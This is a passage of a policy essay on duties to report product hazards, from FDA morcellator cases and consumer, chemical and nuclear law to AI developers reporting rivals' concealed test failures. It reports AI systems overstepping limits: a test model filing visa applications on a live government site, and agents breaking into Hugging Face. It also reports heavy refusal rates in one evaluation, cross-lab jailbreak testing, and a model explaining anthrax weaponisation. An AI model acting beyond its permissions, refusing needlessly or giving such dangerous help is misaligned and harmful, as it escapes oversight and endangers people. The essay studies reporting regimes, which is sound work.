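In December 2013, 22 years after clearing the first morcellator, the FDA received its first formal reports that one of the devices had spread a hidden cancer. That month, The Wall Street Journal published an article about Amy Reed, an anaesthesiologist whose hidden cancer a morcellator had spread during surgery at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. She and her husband campaigned publicly against the device.

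Robert Lamparter, a hospital pathologist in Pennsylvania, later told the press that he had warned the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson in 2006 that its morcellator might spread undetected cancer. Under Part 803, hospitals' reports of serious injuries also go only to the manufacturer, so the FDA depends on the manufacturer to pass them on.

In April 2014 the FDA estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had an unsuspected sarcoma. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A professional society said that the FDA had used too few studies and that a rate of 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000 was more accurate. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, began withdrawing its morcellators worldwide in July. In November the FDA warned against using the devices in most women with fibroids.

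GAO asked two hospitals and a doctors' group why doctors had not reported such cases. Their officials said that before November 2014 doctors would probably not have thought the spread of a hidden cancer was reportable, because the morcellator had worked as intended. But under Part 803, harm is reportable if the device may have been a factor in it, even if the device did not malfunction. In its November warning, the FDA said explicitly that it considered the spread of an unsuspected cancer a reportable serious injury.

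By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of cancers spread in this way, though only five concerned events after the November 2014 warning. Manufacturers sent more than 88% of the reports, and patients, families and doctors volunteered about 10%. Hospitals and other facilities sent less than 2%, or at most five reports. Hospitals may have contributed more than this, because some of the manufacturers' reports may have begun as hospital reports of serious injuries. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report old cases, so the total does not show how many reports the duty produced.

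### What the FDA found in 17 hospitals

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals. It had learned that morcellators might have spread cancer in patients there, or that contaminated duodenoscopes (tubes for examining the upper intestine) might have infected them, but it could not find matching reports in its database. Six of the hospitals belonged to MedSun, a programme in which hospitals agree to report device problems to the FDA, according to The Cancer Letter (2016).

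The inspectors recorded violations at 15 of the hospitals. Eleven had failed to notify the FDA of a death within ten working days (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Targets 15 Hospitals Over Significant Deviations from Medical Device Reporting Regulation*). The Los Angeles Times (2016) counted 12, apparently because it included late reports of injuries. The director of risk management at Brigham and Women's said the hospital kept no files beyond what it reported through MedSun. Inspectors therefore could not see how it had decided which deaths and injuries to report.

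The FDA chose hospitals where it already suspected missing reports, so the 15 out of 17 that broke the rules are not an estimate of how often hospitals in general do. But the agency believed these hospitals were not unusual, given how few reports it received nationally. It also found that staff often did not know all the rules or had no training in them.

GAO reported that the FDA had generally concentrated its enforcement on manufacturers, which must investigate every reportable event. The FDA found problems at manufacturers too, in about a third (284 of 875) of the device inspections that included a review of reporting in fiscal year 2015. The FDA decided not to punish the hospitals, according to The Cancer Letter. It met with some of them to agree on corrections and held a public workshop on how hospitals could help monitor devices. The law firm King & Spalding warned that failure to report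 could also affect a hospital's accreditation, which may worry managers more than the small risk of a fine.

The "reasonably suggests" trigger is low, but it produced few known hospital reports in this case because doctors did not connect the harm with the duty to report. Clearer examples of what to report and occasional inspections might have solved that problem, but a lower trigger would not have.

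### Retailers, chemical companies and nuclear suppliers

Three other American laws require companies in a supply chain to report hazards. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers most household products. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the third, its own regulation 10 CFR Part 21.

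| | Consumer products, section 15(b) | Chemicals, section 8(e) | Nuclear parts, Part 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Companies that make, process or distribute the chemical | Directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities |
| Trigger | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | Information that reasonably indicates a safety violation or defect that could create a substantial safety hazard |
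| Deadline | 24 hours | "Immediately", which the EPA generally treats as 30 days, with faster notice in emergencies | Normally up to 60 days to evaluate the problem, 5 working days to tell a responsible officer, then 2 days to notify the NRC |
| If the authority already knows | No duty, if the company actually knows that the authority has adequate information | The same | No duty to notify, if the officer actually knows that the NRC has written notice |

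All three triggers resemble the reasonable-belief test, because they depend on what the evidence supports. A company must therefore report even when its evidence is incomplete. It is exempt only if it actually knows that the authority has been told. Assuming that someone else is dealing with the problem, as some of the American doctors did, is not enough. Part 803 is stricter, since a hospital must report a death even if it knows that the manufacturer has already done so.

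OpenJurist's *Substantial product hazards* shows that the exemption in the consumer law applies to manufacturers, distributors and retailers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is adequately informed when its staff have the required details, as far as they are reasonably available. Suppose a manufacturer tells the CPSC that a heater can overheat but leaves out three fires. A shop that knows about the fires and the omission can't use the manufacturer's report as a reason not to file its own.

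The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires retailers and distributors to report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set a 24-hour deadline for the first notice. A company that is unsure whether it must report may first investigate, normally for up to ten working days. A shop can meet its duty by writing to the manufacturer about the problem and sending the CPSC a copy. This takes little effort and lets the CPSC see what the shop told the manufacturer and when.

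The CPSC has enforced the duty against a retailer, Walmart, which agreed in 2003 to pay $750,000 to settle allegations that it had been slow to report injuries from exercise machines. Walmart denied the allegations. Retailers hear about injuries through returns and complaints, so they may notice a pattern before the manufacturer admits to one.

The chemical law can also apply to a manufacturer's customer. For decades DuPont bought PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, from 3M. In 1981, 3M told DuPont about a study suggesting that PFOA caused defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed to at least one baby in the womb. The EPA learned of this result only in 2001, from a lawyer suing DuPont. The agency accused DuPont of failing to report it and other information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million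 on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

Other companies besides DuPont held back information about chemicals. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced, capped penalties if they searched their files and submitted what they should have reported. More than a hundred companies eventually handed over some 10,000 studies and reports. The duty to report had been in force since 1977, so many of them had misunderstood or ignored it for years. An official who relied only on the companies' reports could not have known what was missing.

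Component suppliers often cannot tell whether a defect is dangerous. A valve maker, for example, may discover that a batch is out of specification but not know whether a plant can operate safely with it. If a supplier decides that it cannot evaluate the problem, the nuclear rules give it five working days from that decision to tell affected customers, so that they can evaluate it. Customers must also state in their purchase orders that Part 21 applies, so a supplier cannot claim later that it did not know the part was for a reactor. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the NRC face personal fines.

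### Why these laws do not ask who is guilty

An American hospital enters on the form the device's brand, model and lot number, the patient's details and a description of what happened. The list in eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* does not include what the manufacturer knew or whether it broke the law, so the hospital can complete the form from its own records.

A duty to report misconduct would require much more. The hospital would have to find out whether the manufacturer had seen the same failure in its own tests, whether it had to disclose those tests, and whether it had withheld them on purpose. Nearly all the evidence would be in the manufacturer's files, and more patients might die before the hospital obtained it, if it ever did.

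An outsider that reports a hazard also has less reason to fear a defamation lawsuit, because it accuses nobody. A customer may find it easier to keep working with the manufacturer. The authority also learns of dangers that nobody has concealed, including those the manufacturer has not noticed. A pump that delivers the wrong dose is just as dangerous to patients when its maker is unaware of the fault as when its maker is hiding it.

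Hazard reports can still expose concealment. When a hospital reports a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, the manufacturer must then file its own report. If it never does, the FDA can ask why. The FDA began its hospital inspections after a similar comparison between events it had heard about elsewhere and the reports in its database. The FDA loses this check when a hospital reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer.

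The main weakness of a duty to report hazards is that it misses concealment that leaves no visible danger. If a manufacturer falsified a test but the device worked well anyway, a hospital would have nothing to report. Covering such cases would require a separate duty to report misconduct, which only the few outsiders with access to the manufacturer's records could meet.

### A company that builds on someone else's model

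Suppose a company sells factories a maintenance assistant built on a frontier developer's model. In April, two of the assistant's 50,000 answers tell a worker to open a machine without cutting its power. The developer updates the model on 1 May, and that month the number rises to 20 out of 50,000. A worker follows one of these answers and loses two fingers.

A rule like the one for hospitals would require the company to report the injury. A rule like the one for shops could apply before anyone is hurt, because 20 such answers might reasonably support the conclusion that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. Earlier reporting makes more sense for software that thousands of people use at once.

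The company has the questions, the answers, their dates and the name of the model version. It also knows which instructions and manuals it added to the model. If the developer still offers the April version, the company can put the same questions to both versions and check whether the update caused the difference.

But the company cannot see the developer's internal tests. If run 47 produced the same dangerous answers in March and the developer dropped it from the published report, the company would not know. It also can't see other customers' failures or what the developer changed in training. It may not be able to tell whether the model or the company's own instructions caused the problem. As with nuclear suppliers, a reporting rule could let the company pass on the evidence without first determining the cause.

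A regulator that received the report could ask the developer for every test of the May version, and might then find run 47. It could also combine reports. If ten companies each reported two or three such answers, one company's examples might be too few to blame the model, but the regulator would have 20 to 30 to compare.

Customers are much less likely to discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Ordinary users do not ask for such help, and a criminal who received it would not report it. Like the morcellator, the model would be working as intended when it answered the question. A hazard rule for AI would need to include dangerous help explicitly, as the FDA eventually did with the spread of hidden cancers.

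Evaluators can look for these abilities, and a hazard duty could apply to them as well. An evaluator that saw run 47 would report that the model had failed a valid test, without deciding why the developer had left out the result. If the rule included the exemption in the consumer and chemical laws, the evaluator could stay silent once it knew that the regulator had the full result. An honest developer could show the evaluator what it had submitted, but if the developer had hidden the failure, the evaluator would have to report it.

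None of the American hazard laws described here would require the company with the maintenance assistant to report. The factory would have to tell the workplace-safety regulator about the amputation within 24 hours, but it would not specifically have to identify the model. In Europe, deployers of high-risk systems will have wider duties from December 2027.

Some American customers already have to report harm from AI, because Part 803 applies to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. Suppose the hospital in the earlier Spanish example were in Ohio, and its software missed 36 of 400 strokes. If two of those patients died and the errors may have contributed, the hospital would have to report both deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer. The 9% failure rate alone would require a report in Spain but not in Ohio. Even the deaths might go unreported if the hospital's doctors saw them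 only as missed diagnoses, much as surgeons had not seen the spread of cancer as a device problem.

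## Competitors who know of a rival's misconduct

No American or European law appears to require one AI developer to report safety facts that another has concealed. Product-safety laws bind companies that make, sell or use a dangerous product, and a competitor usually does none of these with its rival's product. The American state laws on AI require each developer to report its own incidents. The EU's AI Act gives a competitor duties only if it also has another role, such as using the rival's high-risk system.

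Nothing published so far suggests that the latest federal demand requires developers to report incidents involving a rival's models, either. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a new White House task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their own models. The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

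American chemical law comes closest to requiring competitors to report, because a manufacturer must report evidence that a chemical it makes poses a substantial risk, even if the evidence comes from a rival's study. Two makers of the same solvent could therefore both have to report one study. AI developers sell different models, so a similar rule would cover only weaknesses that their models share, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of more than one model.

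### How rivals find out

Staff carry knowledge between developers. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* notes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Researchers still move between the companies. An engineer who changes jobs may know that her old employer dropped a failed test, but her duty of confidence makes that knowledge risky for her new employer too. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation. A company that reported what a recruit had told it would be admitting to holding a rival's confidential information.

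A shared contractor can also connect rivals, as Irregular did in July 2026, and so can an attack on a service that several of them use. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A rival that found traces of the same attack in its own account would have known just as little about who was behind it.

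Rivals learn more when they test each other's models directly.

### The tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models through the developer API. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the tests. To reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, they exchanged results before both published their findings on 27 August.

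Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) give Anthropic's account in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four OpenAI models and found none "egregiously misaligned", though all showed some worrying behaviour in simulations. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated criminals, and GPT-4.1 explained how to weaponise anthrax.

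OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their instructions well when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models invent facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

OpenAI wrote that laboratories should continue to "hold each other accountable". The exercise let the two companies do this only for behaviour that an outsider could observe. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and the terms they described did not give them access to each other's internal test records.

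If Anthropic had found that an OpenAI model failed a test OpenAI said it had passed, that would have been grounds for suspicion, but hardly for a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lied. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. OpenAI could honestly have got a better result with its own test software.

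A developer can also end this kind of access when it likes. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a summary of a trade-press article, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares, and with whom

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023, provides a more permanent channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

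- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum take part in its information-sharing. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information on improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

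Governments are not part of the agreement. In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still described sharing information with them as something to explore. The Forum's director told Congress that many developers have separate voluntary channels to the American government (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But a developer can use such a channel to discuss only its own models.

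A member that learned something alarming through the Forum might not be free to tell a regulator. According to the May paper, members may use shared information only in nine ways, including improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and designing tests. Reporting another member to an authority is not one of them. The full agreement may contain an exception, but a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the agreement is not public.

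The Forum also warns against designing such arrangements so that sharing triggers a duty to report, because companies would then share less. The argument is reasonable, though it also serves the interests of the Forum's members. A developer would hesitate to tell five rivals about a new jailbreak if each of them had to inform a regulator. A duty to report concealed test results would deter much less sharing, since a developer that hides a failure from the public is unlikely to tell its competitors about it anyway.

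### Accusations so far

Developers' staff sometimes criticise other developers in public. In July 2025 Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. xAI published one the following month. Neither critic needed confidential information, because anyone could see that the report was missing.

Companies have made more formal accusations about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about it, and Anthropic and Google published accounts of attempts to distill their own models. Anthropic named three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Distillation can be a safety problem because, as Meserole told Congress, it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the accusers were also victims, and they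 were using evidence from their own records to protect their own products.

There seems to be no public case of one frontier developer formally reporting another for hiding a safety result. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. In the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests, the AI firms disclosed what their own models had done.

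Competitors also rarely reported fraud in the study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues. Rivalry is evidently not enough to make companies report each other. A developer may know too little to report a rival, or may fear that the rival will report it in return. After a summer in which four developers had similar incidents, none of them could be confident of avoiding harm if they reported each other.

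### How antitrust leniency starts a race

Competition authorities have persuaded rivals to inform on each other, but only when the rivals broke the law together. A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices or rig bids, and its members hold most of the evidence. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, which it rewrote in 1993, the first member to report can escape criminal prosecution. It must report promptly after discovering the crime, cooperate fully and do its best to compensate the victims. A company that coerced the others or clearly led the cartel does not qualify.

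The second company to report a cartel gets no immunity, though it may get a lower fine for cooperating. Lawyers can therefore ask for a "marker", which holds the client's place in the queue while it collects evidence. The European Commission has a similar policy. In 2016 it fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a cartel. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had reported the cartel.

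A hypothetical cartel of two companies shows how the race to report starts. If neither reports, each expects to earn another $100 million from the cartel and has a 20% chance of a $400 million fine, for an average gain of $20 million. If one reports first, it earns no further profit and pays no fine, while the other is fined $400 million. A company therefore does better by staying silent only if it thinks the chance that its partner will report is below about 5%, so a rumour that the partner has hired a competition lawyer could be enough to make it report.

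American officials say that about one company a year applied for leniency under the old policy and more than one a month under the new one. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated from twenty years of cases that leniency made authorities 62% more likely to detect a cartel and reduced the formation of new ones by 59%. Both figures depend on his model of how cartels behave, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Applications have fallen in many countries since about 2015, perhaps because confessing also exposes a company to lawsuits from its customers.

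Leniency for the first to confess gives a bystander no reason to report. A developer that learns a rival has hidden a run has broken no law, so it has no penalty to escape. Leniency could help if several developers had agreed to omit from their reports a test that all their models had failed. The first to confess would escape punishment, so each would have a reason to confess before the others did.

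### Suspicious trades under Article 16

EU financial law requires some firms to report misconduct they suspect in others. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, covers anyone who arranges or executes trades professionally, including brokers and fund managers. These firms must have systems to detect suspicious orders, and must notify the regulator without delay when they have a "reasonable suspicion" that an order or trade could be insider dealing or market manipulation. They must report a suspicious order even if the customer cancels it, and may not tell the customer about the report. Each member state must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks the rule at no less than €2.5 million or 2% of its annual turnover.

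Suppose an investment firm asks a broker to buy an unusually large number of shares in a small company, and a takeover bid doubles their price the next morning. The size and timing of the order may be enough for a reasonable suspicion, even if the broker does not know that anyone leaked the news. Competing with the customer in other business does not excuse the broker from reporting.

However, the broker's duty covers only trades it handles. A firm that merely notices a competitor's strange orders on an exchange generally does not have to report them. Britain kept its own version of Article 16 after leaving the EU, and its regulator has a separate form that firms can use to report such observations voluntarily.

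AI legislation could make the same distinction. A developer would have to report an attack on its own systems by a rival's model, or a dangerous result from a test it ran itself. It could choose whether to report what a new recruit said about her old employer. Mandatory reports would then rest on the developer's own logs, which a regulator could check.

### What a competitor offers, and the harm it could do

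A competitor's researchers can often judge a rival's test better than a regulator can. If a developer claims that it discarded a run because the test was broken, people who have built similar tests will know whether that is plausible. They may also recognize a dangerous ability in the rival's model early, if their own model developed it a few months before.

Competitors also have an obvious motive to exaggerate. Some lawyers report opponents for tactical reasons, and drug companies have done something similar on a larger scale through petitions to the FDA, which anyone may file about the safety of a medicine. Makers of brand-name drugs have often filed them against cheaper copies that were close to approval. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that the FDA denied about nine in ten petitions of this kind between 2011 and 2015. Some of the companies may have been sincerely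 mistaken, but their petitions still took up officials' time.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA not to delay approving a drug because of such a petition unless public health required it. Petitioners must also certify when they first learned the facts and who is paying them. An AI regulator could ask competitors for the same information. A developer that reported a danger in the week of its rival's product launch, after knowing about it for eight months, would then have to disclose the delay.

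A false report could also lead to a defamation claim. American law generally gives some protection to people who report to officials in good faith, though the details vary by state. People who go to the press have less protection. Trade secrets are a harder problem because the federal immunity for disclosing them is for individuals. An engineer who has changed jobs can use it, but her new employer may not be able to.

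Fear of antitrust law is common but partly misplaced. Since two Supreme Court decisions in the 1960s, the antitrust laws have generally not applied to companies that ask the government to act, unless the request is a sham. A developer that writes to a regulator on its own is therefore fairly safe. The risk arises when developers discuss the matter with each other first, and especially when they agree on a response, such as delaying their releases together.

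According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former enforcers doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety, and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The article compares exchanging technical warnings to sharing cybersecurity information, which American agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It considers the legality of a coordinated slowdown more doubtful.

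Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. The lawyers have some reason for caution, because in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. But OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that his company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

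### A duty, a reward or a protected permission

Congress has so far favoured permitting companies to share information over requiring it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A developer could use it to share signs of an attack by a rival's model, but not to report that the model failed a test, because a failed test is not a cyberattack.

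A bill introduced in July 2026 would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes an antitrust safe harbour for AI companies that share information about certain security risks. Companies would have to prove they qualified and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, and they would remain liable for acting in bad faith. The bill's sponsors reportedly had it added to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by early November. The published summary mentions no duty to tell a regulator what a rival has concealed.

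Rewards already exist in a few areas. The False Claims Act rewards those who expose fraud against the federal government, and a company's competitors can sue under it too. If a developer won a federal contract by lying about a failed test, a rival with evidence could sue. Since July 2025 the Justice Department has also offered individuals up to 30% of the fine in some antitrust cases.

| Risk | Duty | Reward | Protected permission |
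|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious reports | A hostile rival can say it had no choice | Money adds to the motive to exaggerate | A rival can still choose a damaging moment |
| Defamation claims | Reporters have a strong defence if the law required the report | Reporters need a separate immunity | Good-faith reporters are immune |
| Leaked trade secrets | The duty can override confidentiality, but rivals may share less | Companies may question recruits in search of secrets | Companies can report in confidence to a regulator |
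| Antitrust exposure | Low if each company reports alone | Low if each company reports alone | Low, and the law can also cover joint reports |
| Silence | A penalty discourages it | Only those who value the money more than good relations will speak | Companies that fear retaliation can stay silent |

A reward for reporting misconduct seems the worst choice for competing developers. They already gain when a rival gets into trouble, and a share of a fine would mean little to companies of their size. A reward makes more sense for individual engineers, who risk their careers by reporting.

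A general duty would also be unwise, because much of what developers know about each other is second-hand. If suspicion were enough to trigger the duty, each company's lawyers would have to consider reporting every story a recruit told about her last job. Cautious companies would report too much, and might stop testing each other's models and sharing jailbreaks.

A protected permission to report suits this kind of knowledge better. Suppose a recruit tells her new employer that her old one hid run 47. The new employer could pass her account to a regulator in confidence, stating when it heard the account and that it had not seen the file. The regulator could then ask for the file, and the new employer would not have to accuse anyone publicly or collect more of its rival's secrets.

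Permission alone would probably produce few reports, judging by how seldom competitors expose each other now. A narrow duty modelled on Article 16 could fill part of the gap. It would require a developer to report serious dangers that it had itself recorded, in a joint test or an attack on its own systems, unless it knew that someone had already told the regulator. Developers could also try this by agreement. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body's membership rules could require them to report such dangers to a regulator, but a member that disliked the rule might leave.
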